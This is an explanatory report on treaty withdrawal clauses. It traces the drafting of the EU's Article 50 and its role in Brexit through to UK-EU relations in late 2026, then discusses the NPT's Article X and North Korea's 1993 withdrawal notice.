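Greenland's exit showed that the members could shrink the Community by agreement. Hillion notes that they did so through the ordinary treaty revision procedure, so they evidently did not regard "unlimited duration" as an obstacle. Wieduwilt treats the episode as proof that they could have released a whole state the same way.

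Greenland's departure proved little about whether a member state could leave without the others' consent. Athanassiou denies that it is a direct precedent, because Greenland was a territory of a member that stayed and because the exit was negotiated. Denmark remained bound by the treaties, so it had to get them amended to stop applying them to part of its territory. A state leaving altogether could have argued that it needed no amendment because it was ending its obligations. An opponent of unilateral exit could reply that if Greenland's departure required ten ratifications, Britain's or Greece's could hardly require fewer. Neither conclusion follows from the Greenland case, because nobody in the talks claimed a right to leave without consent.

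Greenland's departure was also much simpler than a member state's would have been. It had no vote of its own among the governments and no judge at the Court of Justice. Its economic interests centred on one industry, fishing, and it could trade fishing rights the Community wanted for market access and money. Even so, the talks and ratifications took most of three years.

Algeria had left the Community's territory earlier, with even less procedure. It was legally part of France in 1957, and the founding treaty named it and applied some of the common market's rules there. When Algeria became independent in 1962, the treaty no longer had a legal basis there. The members did not negotiate an exit treaty, and they left Algeria's name in the text until the Maastricht revision thirty years later. For some years its trading position was unclear, and individual members treated its goods differently.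 Algeria left the Community only as a result of leaving France, so its case is even weaker evidence than Greenland's about a member's right to withdraw.

Greenland remains outside the EU in 2026, as a Danish territory associated with it. EU boats still pay to fish in its waters under an agreement concluded in 2021, and the EU has set aside €225 million for the island for 2021 to 2027, mainly for education and sustainable growth. Greenlanders are EU citizens because they hold Danish nationality, although most EU law does not apply in Greenland. Returning would be easier than leaving was in one respect, because since 2009 EU governments have been able to change the status of a Danish, French or Dutch territory without a new treaty that every parliament must ratify. They can do so by unanimous decision at the request of the member state concerned. An independent Greenland could not use this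 route and would have to apply for membership like any other European state.

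## Why did the EU adopt Article 50, and what does it say?

The EU first drafted an exit clause at the Convention on the Future of Europe, an assembly that met from February 2002 to July 2003 to prepare a constitution for the Union. Its 105 members came from national governments and parliaments, the European Parliament and the European Commission, the EU's executive. The 13 countries then applying to join also sent delegates. Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, a former French president, chaired both the Convention and the Praesidium, the steering group that wrote the drafts. The Convention worked by consensus. Ganderson, Donati and colleagues (2024) note in *A Very European Way Out* that Giscard refused to define "consensus", which left him a good deal of control over the text.

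### The rival proposals

Four delegates proposed a withdrawal clause in autumn 2002. Andrew Duff, a British Liberal Democrat in the European Parliament, wanted members to be able to leave on terms agreed with the Union. When the Daily Telegraph suggested that leaving without such rules would be easier and more democratic, Duff replied that this would guarantee "maximum disruption for everyone concerned". He was a federalist and thought that if reluctant members left, the others might be able to integrate further.

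Alain Lamassoure, a French member of the European Parliament, wanted conditions strict enough to deter any state from leaving, but he expected even such a limited right to weaken the complaint that Europe was becoming a superstate. Robert Badinter, a French parliamentarian and constitutional lawyer, wanted the Court of Justice to arbitrate. Only Peter Hain, the British government's delegate, put the leaving state in charge, with a draft that let it withdraw without anyone's permission.

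Giscard's outline of the constitution, published on 28 October 2002, reserved Article 46 for a withdrawal clause. Parker (2002) had reported the plan in the Financial Times four days earlier. Giscard said at the time that the EU would never be a prison, but that leaving would require a fair assessment of the terms.

Two more drafts followed in December. The Commission's draft would have let a state leave only when the members revised the constitution, so that a government opposed to further integration could leave instead of blocking it. Elmar Brok, a German Christian Democrat, left a withdrawal clause out of his draft because he thought it would undermine solidarity. He added that if members could leave, the Union should also consider a power to expel them.

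### Draft Article 46

The steering group published its text on 2 April 2003. Under it, a state that decided to leave would notify the Council, where national ministers meet, and then negotiate an agreement with the Union. The constitution would stop applying to that state when the agreement took effect or, if there was none, two years after the notice.

The European Convention's *Document du Praesidium* (2003) explains that a withdrawal agreement was desirable but could not be a condition of leaving, since this would make the idea of voluntary withdrawal meaningless. The drafters based part of the procedure on the Vienna Convention. They also warned that the legal consequences of leaving without an agreement needed to be examined, and suggested adding provisions on this if necessary, but the final article contains none.

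The Commission disliked the draft. One senior official told the weekly European Voice that governments could use the threat of leaving "as a blackmail against their fellows" (Spinant, 2003). Commissioners also feared that a state might leave the EU but keep most of its economic benefits by staying in the European Economic Area, which extends the single market to some non-members. Voters in Ireland and Denmark had each rejected an EU treaty, and both governments worried about encouraging Eurosceptics, although they had softened their objections by April. Commissioner Michel Barnier proposed a compromise that would let a state leave if it refused to accept a change to the constitution.

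### The debate of April 2003

The full Convention debated the article on 24 and 25 April. BBC News' *EU forum backs exit clause* (2003) reported that most delegates accepted it. EUobserver described the Convention as split over whether the article would appease Eurosceptics or strengthen them. Both reports can be right, since many delegates who accepted a withdrawal clause wanted to change its terms.

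The German parliamentarian Jürgen Meyer proposed deleting the article. He wrote that it contradicted the goal of an ever closer union and that opponents of Europe would abuse it. He accepted that no state could be forced to stay, but saw no reason to advertise the fact. In the debate he predicted that Eurosceptics would call for withdrawal whenever Brussels proposed something difficult. Gijs de Vries, for the Dutch government, objected that a union that states could leave at any time would be no different in kind from the international postal union.

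Delegates from the Baltic states answered with their countries' history in mind. Liene Liepina, a Latvian parliamentarian, said that people at home were asking whether they really wanted to go from one union to another. Henrik Hololei of the Estonian government said that he would find it very difficult to defend the constitution in his country without the article. Frans Timmermans, from the Dutch parliament, sympathised with them but wanted to let a state leave only when the members made a new treaty, by the same procedure it had used to join, and with an agreement that both sides accepted.

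Delegates also submitted more than forty written amendments. Those below all failed.

| Proposed change | Supporters | Whom it would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Allow exit only to a state that rejects a treaty change | 20 signatories, including the French and Belgian governments | The Union |
| Remove the two-year limit, so that talks could go on indefinitely | Several pro-integration delegates | The Union |
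| Ban re-entry for 20 years, or for five | Lamassoure; Pál Vastagh, a Hungarian socialist | The Union |
| Cut the limit to one year | Jens-Peter Bonde and David Heathcoat-Amory, Danish and British Eurosceptics; Vastagh | Mainly the leaving state |
| Let the leaving state attend the others' talks about its exit | Bonde and Heathcoat-Amory | The leaving state |

The steering group's revised text appeared on 26 May 2003 in the European Convention's *Draft Constitution, Volume I*. Under it, the heads of government would set guidelines for the negotiations, the two-year period could be extended, and a former member that wanted to rejoin would have to go through the ordinary accession procedure. The steering group kept the unconditional right to leave, reasoning that many people believed this right existed even without a clause, so the new article could hardly make leaving depend on an agreement.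 It also called the article "an important political signal" to anyone who thought members could not leave the Union.

The Convention adopted its draft constitution by consensus that summer, and governments signed a version of it in 2004. French and Dutch voters rejected the constitution in referendums the following year, for reasons unrelated to the exit clause. Governments then moved much of its content into the Lisbon Treaty, and the clause became Article 50 of the Treaty on European Union. Ganderson and colleagues found that the clause played no part in the controversies over ratifying Lisbon.

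### John Kerr's part

John Kerr, a retired British diplomat who was the Convention's Secretary-General, probably wrote much of Article 50's wording, but delegates made the first proposals and Giscard decided to include a clause. Newspapers often call Kerr the man who wrote Article 50, and so does the headline of Kerr (2017), *I wrote Article 50 and I know government can reverse Brexit*, though the biographical note under the same article credits the Convention. Huysmans names Kerr as the drafter and adds that he pushed in 2007 for the clause to go into the Lisbon Treaty.

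Kerr's account of the clause's purpose differs from the Convention's own documents. The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, quotes him as saying he had expected a state to use it, if ever, after a coup, when the EU had suspended its membership and an angry dictator wanted to leave. In *Brexit* (2019), from the radio station LBC, he said the aim was to reduce the "legal chaos" of such a departure. The steering group's two commentaries on the article don't mention dictators. Still, a neighbouring article let the Union suspend a member's voting rights while keeping it bound by its obligations, so it was reasonable to plan for the scenario. Kerr also said in 2017 that the clause was partly meant to undermine British Eurosceptics' claim that their country was trapped.

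### Why the delegates accepted an exit

Huysmans attributes the clause to the EU's 2004 enlargement. The ten countries about to join had an average income of about €8,600 per person, compared with €29,100 in the fifteen existing members. They expected to gain from farm and regional subsidies, which richer members might later vote to reduce. Earlier entrants could have blocked such a change in most areas, but by 2003 the Council took many decisions by qualified majority, a weighted vote that no single state can veto. The ten newcomers together had exactly the 37 votes needed to block a proposal, but only 33 without Cyprus and Malta.

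A veto would have protected the newcomers better, but it would have constrained the older members more. A state with a veto can block any change it dislikes, whereas a state with only a right to leave can't credibly threaten to use it until membership as a whole has become a bad deal. Until then, the majority can still make changes that the state opposes. Huysmans therefore expects the core of a union to offer newcomers a right to leave instead of a veto. His other example is Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean federation of two islands. Nevis has three of the eleven seats in the federal parliament, and its negotiators obtained a right to secede before independence in 1983.

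To test the idea, he read the amendments and speeches on Article 46 and coded the positions of 94 of the 189 delegates and alternates from the fifteen member states and the ten countries about to join. He counted delegates as favouring a "free exit right" only if they wanted neither to delete the clause nor to attach conditions such as a compulsory agreement. About a third qualified. A second reader agreed with his coding of 92 per cent of the texts.

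Huysmans then sorted the countries by income per head. Those poorer than Portugal or richer than Belgium lay outside the range in which a qualified majority could be expected to settle policy. With other characteristics held at their averages, delegates from the poorer group were 54 percentage points more likely to favour a free exit than those from the middle group. For the richer group, which included Britain and Denmark, the difference was 46 points. Counting all the delegates who expressed no view as supporters of the draft reduces the difference for the poorer group to 32 points.

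The estimate for the poorer countries rests on about 17 delegates. Eight of the nine countries in that group had been under communist rule until about 1990, so the effect of low income is hard to separate from the effect of remembering Soviet domination. Huysmans controls for the three Baltic states, which had been part of the Soviet Union, but not for countries such as Poland and Hungary, which the Soviet Union had dominated. The speeches by Liepina and Hololei were about freedom to leave, and the passages quoted in the two studies do not mention subsidies.

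Ganderson and colleagues thought a single yes-or-no coding hid the more important argument. They coded 190 interventions by 123 delegates, this time including those from Bulgaria, Romania and Turkey, recording whether each intervention accepted an exit clause and whether it gave control of the process to the Union or to the leaving state. Thirty-seven delegates wanted to delete the article. More than four-fifths of the amendments accepted an exit clause, and 86 per cent leaned towards control by the Union. The researchers conclude that a procedure favouring the Union helped to make the clause acceptable to people who wanted deeper integration. Some who had been reluctant feared that, under general treaty law, a departing state could play the other members off against each other.

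These counts overstate the number of independent opinions, because an amendment with many signatories produced many interventions. Of the 37 delegates who wanted to delete the article, 22 had signed one joint proposal from the centre-right European People's Party group, including all nine of the delegates from post-communist candidate countries who wanted it deleted.

The two studies differ partly because they classify the same proposals differently. Huysmans counts a delegate who would allow exit only when the treaties changed as an opponent of free exit, while Ganderson and colleagues count the same delegate as accepting exit on the Union's terms. So Huysmans can find that candidate countries favoured free exit more than the core did, while Ganderson and colleagues find that those countries' delegates mostly wanted the Union in control.

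They also disagree about who was responsible for the clause. Huysmans (2019), in *Enlargement and exit*, the published version of his study, holds that the eastern countries demanded it. Ganderson and colleagues trace it to British, French and German politicians and to Giscard, and found no explicit mention of the candidates' fears in the first proposals. Their account of the clause's origins fits the documents better. The candidates signed their accession treaty on 16 April 2003, before the main debate, and joined in May 2004, more than five years before any exit clause took effect. The clause seems unlikely to have been a condition of their joining, although the prospect of one may have helped governments win their accession referendums. Jean-Luc Dehaene, the Convention's vice-chairman, told Le Monde in 2003 that not feeling locked in could matter psychologically in countries with a Eurosceptic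 tendency.

### The text, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 of Article 50 allows any member to decide to withdraw "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements". The state needs no grounds or consent, and it can leave at any time after joining. This is the rule that most favours the leaving state, and Timmermans and the French and Belgian governments had tried to restrict it.

Under paragraph 2, the departing state notifies the European Council, which consists of the heads of state or government. It has no deadline for giving notice, so it can choose when the withdrawal period begins. After that, the Union has most of the procedural advantages. The European Council sets guidelines for the negotiations, and the article's final text applies the EU's usual rules for opening treaty talks with outside countries. The remaining governments can therefore agree on a common position before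 talks with the departing state begin.

Under Article 50(2), the withdrawal agreement must take account of the framework for the leaving state's "future relationship with the Union". A leaving state can cite this wording to argue for discussing future trade early. In remarks reported by the journalists' association AEJ, Kerr accused the EU of ignoring it in the dispute over the order of the Brexit talks. But the paragraph does not set an order for talks or oblige the Union to conclude a trade agreement before the state leaves.

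The Council approves the withdrawal agreement by a qualified majority of at least 72 per cent of the remaining states, or 20 when 27 remain, with at least 65 per cent of their population. According to the April commentary, unanimity would probably have been necessary under the law of the time. Dick Roche, an Irish government delegate, proposed unanimity, and Ganderson and colleagues count his amendment as favouring states over the Union. But it would have done little for the leaving state, which has no vote on the agreement and would have had to satisfy every other government. The majority rule helps both sides to reach a deal. The European Parliament must also consent, which gives the Union a second chance to refuse the terms, although members elected in the leaving state may vote.

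Under paragraph 3, the state's membership ends when the agreement takes effect or, failing that, two years after the notice. The limit protects the leaving state from endless talks, but it also puts pressure on whichever side would lose more if time ran out. That will usually be the leaving state, since it would lose its existing arrangements with all the others at once. The European Council can extend the period only by unanimity and with the leaving state's agreement. Each remaining government can therefore refuse more time or ask for something in return, but together they cannot keep the state in against its will. The article does not specify whether a state may revoke its notice, so the Court of Justice had to decide this during Brexit.

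Paragraph 4 excludes the leaving state's representatives from Council and European Council discussions and decisions about its exit. This favours the Union, because the remaining members can compare their positions and settle their differences in private. The leaving state keeps its vote on all other business until it leaves.

Under paragraph 5, a former member that wants to return must apply under Article 49 like any other European country. Every member must agree to admit it and ratify the terms. It has no right to the special terms it had before. Kerr warned in 2017 that Britain would lose its budget rebate, a long-standing reduction in its payments to the EU, if it left and later applied to rejoin.

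## How did Article 50 shape Brexit?

British voters chose to leave the EU on 23 June 2016, by 52 per cent to 48. The Article 50 procedure begins only when a government gives notice, so the vote did not start it. David Cameron, the prime minister, had promised to notify the EU straight after a vote to leave, but he resigned instead and left the decision to his successor, Theresa May.

### Choosing when to notify

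Vote Leave, the main campaign for leaving, had wanted informal talks before Britain gave the notice that would start Article 50's two-year period. Within a week of the referendum, the other 27 heads of government refused "negotiations of any kind" until Britain had given notice. Andrew Duff, who had proposed an exit clause in 2002, reproduces their statement in *Brexit: How was it for you?* (2019).

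Article 50 describes a negotiation that follows the notice, but it does not forbid earlier talks, and the other 27 member states could have explored terms informally. Their refusal put pressure on Britain, which could find out what was on offer only by giving notice and so starting a deadline that would probably hurt it more than them. May could still choose when to notify, but she gave up that control in October 2016 by promising to do so by the end of March 2017, before her cabinet had agreed what kind of relationship it wanted with the EU.

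### The Miller case

Article 50 lets each member state decide to withdraw under its own constitution, and British lawyers disagreed about what Britain's required. The government claimed that ministers could give notice under the royal prerogative, the powers they exercise in the Crown's name without asking Parliament. These powers include making and leaving treaties. Gina Miller, an investment manager, challenged the government's claim in court.

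The Supreme Court ruled against the government in January 2017, by eight judges to three. The majority reasoned that Parliament had made EU law a source of British law in 1972. Leaving would therefore remove rights that Parliament had granted, and ministers could not do that alone. The dissenting judges thought the 1972 Act gave effect to EU law only for as long as the treaties applied to Britain, which left ministers free to end them. All eleven agreed that the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures had no veto.

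Both sides in Miller accepted that Britain could not withdraw its notice, and the judges assumed this without ruling on it. This made the case against the government easier, because a notice that Britain could not withdraw was bound to end people's rights. Nearly two years later, the EU's Court of Justice held that a state could withdraw its notice.

The Miller ruling barely delayed Brexit. The House of Commons backed a short bill on 1 February by 498 votes to 114, and May gave notice on 29 March 2017, within her own deadline. The European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018 mattered more, because it allowed the government to ratify an exit agreement only if the Commons approved it. Neither Article 50 nor the ruling required that vote.

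### Money, citizens and Ireland first

The 27 governments adopted their negotiating guidelines on 29 April 2017. The EU would discuss trade only after Britain had made "sufficient progress" on three matters: the rights of EU citizens in Britain and British citizens in the EU, the money Britain owed, and how to avoid a hard border between Northern Ireland and the Irish Republic. The guidelines also ruled out separate deals between Britain and individual members.

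David Davis, the minister in charge of Brexit, had predicted that this order would be the row of the summer. He accepted it on the first day of talks, 19 June. By then Britain had used nearly three months of the two years, partly on a general election in which May lost her majority.

The 27 remaining member states, not Article 50, set the EU's order of business. Duff points out that the article does not mention a transition period or use the word "orderly" either. But the clause helped the 27 to impose their plan, because it let them agree guidelines without Britain present and set a time limit that made a long argument about procedure damaging for the British side.

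Britain's position shifted most clearly on money. In March 2017 a House of Lords committee concluded that if Britain left without an agreement, nobody could enforce a financial claim against it under EU law. In September, Theresa May offered to keep paying into the EU budget then in force and asked for a transition of about two years. In December, just before the summit that would decide whether trade talks could begin, she accepted a method for calculating Britain's payments that also covered spending the EU had approved while Britain was a member.

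The Treasury put the "divorce bill" at £35 billion to £39 billion. Britain's official forecaster, the Office for Budget Responsibility, estimated it at £37.1 billion in March 2018. Of that, £16.4 billion was ordinary budget contributions up to the end of 2020, so a large part of the bill paid for continued participation rather than for leaving. The estimate later fell to about £33 billion because Britain stayed longer than planned and paid some of the money as a member.

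The EU also made concessions. On citizens' rights, it accepted that British courts could refer cases to the Court of Justice for only eight years. On Ireland, the Commission proposed in February 2018 to keep Northern Ireland alone inside the EU's customs territory if no better solution emerged. May said no British prime minister could agree to that, and the November 2018 agreement contained a "backstop" that would have kept the whole United Kingdom in a customs union instead.

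### Could Britain change its mind?

During the talks, members of the Scottish, British and European parliaments and a barrister, Jolyon Maugham, asked the Court of Session in Edinburgh whether Britain could revoke its notice without the other member states' agreement. The first judge dismissed the question as hypothetical because the government did not intend to revoke the notice. The appeal judges thought that MPs needed to know their options before voting on a deal, and in October 2018 they referred the question to the Court of Justice of the European Union. The full court decided the case, *Wightman and Others v Secretary of State for Exiting the European Union* (2018), on 10 December, the day before the Commons was due to vote.

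The British government argued that the case was hypothetical and took no position on whether it could revoke its notice to withdraw. The Commission and the Council agreed that a state could revoke, but only with the unanimous consent of the European Council. They feared that a state might otherwise abuse the right by revoking just before the two years ran out and then notifying again, which would give it unlimited time to negotiate. It might also threaten to revoke whenever it disliked the terms on offer.

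The Court of Justice rejected the consent requirement. Article 50 does not mention revocation, but it requires a state to give notice of its "intention" to leave, and an intention is not final. The state decides on its own to withdraw, so unless another rule applies, it can reverse that decision on its own. The judges also reasoned that since no country can be forced to join the EU, none should be forced out after changing its mind democratically. Forcing it out would conflict with the EU's commitment to democracy and to ever closer ties among its peoples, and would take rights away from citizens. The judges cited the Vienna Convention's rule on revoking a notice, and the fact that the European Convention, which drafted the clause, rejected amendments meant to prevent abuse or make leaving harder. The FIREU Newsletter, a German university publication on EU law, nonetheless criticizes the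 judges for engaging little with the drafting history, which shows that some delegates feared blackmail.

The Court held that a state must revoke in writing, after deciding to under its own constitution, and before a withdrawal agreement takes effect or the negotiating period runs out. The revocation must be "unequivocal and unconditional". It ends the withdrawal procedure, and the state stays in the EU on the terms it had before, which for Britain included its budget rebate and its right to keep the pound.

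Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona, who advised the Court in the case, had also wanted to require that a state revoke in good faith. The Court left this condition out, which Garner (2018), in *The ECJ Confirms that Article 50 Notification can be Unilaterally Revoked*, considers its most important departure from the Advocate General's opinion. Garner approves of the omission because a court would find such a vague duty hard to apply to a sovereign political choice.

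The omission leaves a gap, because the Court set no waiting period. A government could declare that it means to stay, and its successor could notify again a month later. The other worry, about leverage, seems weaker. Several EU leaders had said they would be glad to see Britain stay, so a threat to revoke would have put little pressure on them. A state might more plausibly give notice in the hope of better membership terms. Cameron had used the prospect of a referendum in much this way, and in February 2016 the other governments granted him concessions, which lapsed when voters chose to leave. After Wightman, revocation brings no new terms by itself, though the other members could still offer some to persuade a state to stay.

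Under the Commission's alternative, revocation would have needed unanimity, so any one of 27 governments could have asked Britain to give up its rebate as a condition of staying. Either rule gives someone bargaining power when a state changes its mind about leaving, and the Court preferred to leave that power with the departing state.

Lawyers still disagreed about how Britain would revoke its Article 50 notice. A summary on the legal website Immigration Barrister took the Miller ruling to mean that revocation would need an Act of Parliament, while Garner thought the 2017 Act might already have given the prime minister the power. Britain never had to settle the question, as the Commons twice rejected revocation as a last resort to avoid leaving without a deal, by 293 to 184 in March 2019 and by 292 to 191 in April. Wightman meant that Britain could always have prevented a no-deal exit on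 its own, but only by giving up Brexit.

### The three extensions

Britain could also ask for more time, but an extension needed the consent of every other member state. The Commons rejected May's agreement in January 2019 by 432 votes to 202, and again in March. She asked for an extension nine days before Britain was due to leave.

| Decision | Britain asked for | The 27 granted | What followed |
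|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | 30 June | 22 May if the Commons approved the deal, otherwise 12 April | The Commons rejected the deal a third time |
| April 2019 | 30 June | 31 October | Britain elected members of the European Parliament, and May resigned |
| October 2019 | 31 January 2020 | 31 January 2020, or sooner if both sides ratified | Britain held a general election and left on the last possible day |

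The 27 chose the first two dates themselves. They picked 12 April because Britain had to decide by then whether to take part in the European Parliament elections. They did not want a member state without elected representatives to put the new parliament's legality in doubt. Duff reports that the leaders took eight hours to agree in April. President Macron of France argued for a shorter delay than most of the others wanted.

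Parliament forced the government to make the third request. Boris Johnson, who replaced May in July, had promised to leave on 31 October with or without a deal. Opposition members and rebels from his own party passed the Benn Act, which obliged him to ask for a delay if the Commons had approved neither a deal nor a no-deal exit by 19 October. He sent the letter unsigned, with another explaining why he disagreed with it.

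A month earlier, Duff had predicted that the leaders would set stricter conditions and choose a date that suited them rather than 31 January, but they granted 31 January. On three occasions, any of the 27 governments could have forced Britain out without a deal by vetoing an extension, and none did. A no-deal exit would have harmed their countries too, and a government that cast the veto would have taken much of the blame for the damage to Ireland.

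### Departure

Johnson had meanwhile reached a new agreement with the EU on 17 October. His party won a large majority in December, Parliament passed the necessary law, and Britain left at the end of 31 January 2020.

Under the Withdrawal Agreement, people who had moved between Britain and the EU before the end of 2020 could generally stay and work where they were. Britain would pay the financial settlement over many years. Northern Ireland would follow EU rules on goods and apply EU customs procedures, with checks on some goods arriving from the rest of the United Kingdom. Its assembly would vote periodically on whether to continue most of these arrangements.

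The Withdrawal Agreement also created a transition until 31 December 2020, during which EU law still applied in Britain but Britain had no vote on it. The two sides could have extended the transition by up to two years, but Johnson refused. They concluded a trade agreement on 24 December, a week before the transition ended. The Withdrawal Agreement, not Article 50, set this second deadline.

### Did the clock favour the EU?

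Britain had more to lose if time ran out without a deal. Its government estimated in November 2018 that, after 15 years, a no-deal exit would leave the economy 7.7 per cent smaller than staying in, compared with 4.9 per cent smaller under a typical free-trade agreement. The International Monetary Fund put the long-run loss at up to 1.5 per cent of output for the other 27 member states together, and about 4 per cent for Ireland. These figures come from different models, so they can be compared only roughly. In 2019, British officials drew up a short-term worst case in which lorry traffic across the Channel fell to between 40 and 60 per cent of its normal level.

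This imbalance helps to explain why May's government gave way on the order of talks and on money in 2017. The pressure came from both the two-year deadline and the EU's sequencing of the talks. Companies wanted to know about a transition before making plans to move staff or factories, and Britain could not discuss one until it had satisfied the other 27 member states on money. If trade and money had been negotiated together, Britain might have held out longer on money, even with the same deadline.

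But the deadline did little to move the House of Commons. It rejected May's deal for the third time on 29 March 2019, the day Britain had originally been due to leave. Some members voted against the deal because they wanted a cleaner break and others because they hoped to stop Brexit, and more time pressure could not satisfy both groups. Once an extension seemed likely, members also had less reason to fear the deadline.

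Both sides made concessions in the last weeks before 31 October. The EU reopened an agreement it had declared closed, and dropped the backstop. Johnson accepted a customs border in the Irish Sea, which was close to the Commission's proposal that May had rejected. The deadline may have hurried him, but he also had a political reason. May had depended on the votes of the Democratic Unionist Party, which opposed any separate treatment for Northern Ireland. Duff observes that Johnson had already lost his majority and so no longer needed its votes.

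### Did the clause encourage Brexit?

Critics of Article 50 warned in 2003 that it would help people who wanted to leave the EU. Ganderson and colleagues find no evidence that it strengthened Euroscepticism or inspired the British vote. They studied the drafting of the clause, not voters, so this is a judgement about the record rather than a tested result.

Article 50 does not seem to have been what made leaving attractive in Britain. The 1975 referendum and Labour's later plan to leave both came before the treaties had an exit clause. The 2016 campaign was mainly about immigration, money and sovereignty, and Vote Leave treated Article 50 as a trap to avoid.

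The clause could still have had a small effect that nobody noticed. A lawful procedure makes leaving seem possible, and Cameron might have hesitated to offer a referendum if lawyers had still been arguing over whether Britain could act on the result. Nobody can observe what Britain would have done without an exit clause, so this effect can't be confirmed or ruled out.

### Did Brexit deter other members?

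No other member state has given notice under Article 50, though after the referendum some politicians expected several to follow. Public support for leaving also fell. The European Social Survey, a large academic study, asked people how they would vote in a referendum on their own country's membership. Between 2016–17 and 2020–22, the share who would vote to leave fell from about 29 to 15 per cent in Finland, from 23 to 14 per cent in the Netherlands and from 24 to 16 per cent in France. The share also fell in every other member state with figures for both periods.

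Other events could have caused some of this. Europe's economy recovered from the debt crisis, and the EU bought vaccines and borrowed jointly during the pandemic. In 2021, the political scientist Stefanie Walter provided better evidence by comparing people who held different views of Brexit at the same time, using surveys of nearly 59,000 people in the other 27 countries. Those who thought Brexit was going badly for Britain were less willing to have their own country leave, and those who thought it was going well were more willing. More people thought it was going badly, so deterrence was the larger effect overall. But people who already like the EU may be quicker to believe that leaving it is a disaster, so opinions of the EU probably also influence opinions of Brexit.

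Party programmes changed less uniformly. Marine Le Pen's party in France promised a referendum on EU membership in 2017 but dropped the idea before the 2019 European elections. The Sweden Democrats also stopped calling for an exit in 2019. But the Article 50 process did not deter Alternative for Germany, which adopted German withdrawal as its policy in 2021, after Britain had left, or Geert Wilders's Party for Freedom, which won the 2023 Dutch election with a programme that included a referendum on leaving.

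If Brexit deterred voters abroad from wanting to leave the EU, it is hard to know how much Article 50 contributed. Those voters saw three years of deadlock in London and the prospect of new trade barriers. Article 50's procedure caused some of the deadlock, but Britain would have faced the barriers, and most of its internal divisions, under any exit procedure.

### Britain and the EU in late 2026

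Britain and the EU still base their relations on the agreements that followed the exit. At a summit in Brussels on 20 November 2026, leaders reaffirmed the Withdrawal Agreement, the trade agreement and the 2023 Windsor Framework, which had eased the Northern Irish arrangements. According to the Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026), they had reviewed the trade agreement and found it effective, despite "certain barriers".

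They also agreed to remove most checks on trade in food from March 2028, to link their emissions trading systems, and to let 100,000 young people a year move in each direction for up to three years. The two sides still disagree about university fees for EU students. Quinn (2026) reports in *Burnham insists rejoining EU without a referendum is 'unthinkable'* that EU officials want the dispute resolved within six months and regard the deal as incomplete until then.

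Andy Burnham, prime minister since July 2026, has reopened the question of EU membership but has not made rejoining his policy. In September he raised the prospect of rejoining after the next election, according to The Irish Times' *British PM Andy Burnham raises prospect of UK rejoining European Union* (2026). In November he told the Commons that rejoining without another referendum would be unthinkable. The Business Times' *Burnham's Europe plan still taking shape as Brexit rivals circle* describes ministers as surprised by this and divided over what to do next. Labour's manifesto rules out even the single market, the customs union and free movement for the current parliament, according to the Azerbaijani news agency Report's *UK-EU* (2026).

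The EU has made no offer. António Costa, the president of the European Council, said after the summit that the EU would listen with an open mind once Britain had settled what it wanted, according to Europa Press' *La UE y Reino Unido estrechan lazos en movilidad juvenil* (2026). Duff expected in 2019 that the EU would want to see lasting support for membership in both main parties before readmitting Britain, and the Conservatives still oppose rejoining.

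## What does Article X of the NPT allow, and did North Korea comply with it?

A state can leave the EU without giving a reason, but the NPT requires one. The treaty took effect in 1970. Under it, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which had nuclear weapons before 1967, may keep them but agree to work towards disarmament. In return, the other members promise not to make or acquire any. All members may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

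Members without nuclear weapons must also accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material does not go into weapons. Bunn and Rhinelander explain in *NPT Withdrawal* that the treaty is usually read as allowing these members to produce plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which can fuel a reactor or a bomb. A government can therefore do much of the work toward a bomb while it is a member and finish after it withdraws.

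### What Article X(1) requires

The first paragraph of Article X is a supreme-interests clause. Its words "if it decides" let the departing state judge whether events are grave enough to justify leaving. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, concludes that the legal test is not whether the danger is real. Customary law may require the state to decide in good faith, but the treaty does not appoint anyone to check whether it has.

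The events must be "related to the subject matter of this Treaty", so a quarrel over trade or fishing would not count. But because this phrase comes after "it decides", a government can argue that it also has the right to judge whether the events are related.

A withdrawing state must notify all the other parties and the UN Security Council three months in advance, and its notice must describe the events behind its decision. Article X does not specify what the Council should do with the notice. It also does not require anyone to negotiate with the departing state, whereas Article 50 requires the EU to do so.

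### Where the wording came from

Most of the clause comes from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, describe its origins in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005). The British and American draft of the test ban listed specific grounds for leaving, including a violation by another party and a test by an outside state that endangered the departing party's security. The Americans had China in mind, because they expected it to test a bomb soon and to stay out of the treaty. Some senators might have refused to approve a ban that the United States could not leave in response to a Chinese test.

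Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, thought any state could drop a treaty that threatened its supreme interests. He also wanted to avoid wording that hinted at China. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events", which covered a Chinese test without mentioning one. They dropped a British and American proposal that would have let a departing state call a conference of the parties to assess the situation.

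When American and Soviet negotiators reused this language for the NPT, they added requirements to notify the Security Council and to state the events behind a withdrawal. Brazil objected in February 1968 that the Council's job was to keep the peace, not to take part in treaty withdrawals, but the text was not changed. The American delegate answered that the Council should discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate added that the other parties should hear the reasons from the departing state itself, and that knowing those reasons would help the Council do its work.

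Bunn and Timerbaev infer that the Council may judge a state's reasons and, if its departure threatens the peace, delay or forbid it. The Council probably has that power, but it comes from the UN Charter and applies equally to states that never joined the NPT. Article X gives the Council information and three months in which to use it. The American government took a less restrictive view of the clause in 2005, when its delegate called withdrawal a "sovereign right". Bunn and Timerbaev consider this inconsistent with what the United States had argued in the 1960s.

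### The inspection dispute and the first notice

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985, mainly because the Soviet Union would not otherwise supply it with two reactors. It did not sign a safeguards agreement until 1992, when it also gave the IAEA an inventory of its nuclear material. Inspectors found that the inventory did not match their findings, and concluded that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to see two sites they thought held nuclear waste, but North Korea refused, calling them military sites. In February 1993 the agency demanded a "special inspection", a power it had never used.

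On 12 March 1993 North Korea gave notice of withdrawal under Article X. According to Hansard's *North Korea*, the British minister Douglas Hogg later summarised its grounds in Parliament as Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and the demand for special inspections.

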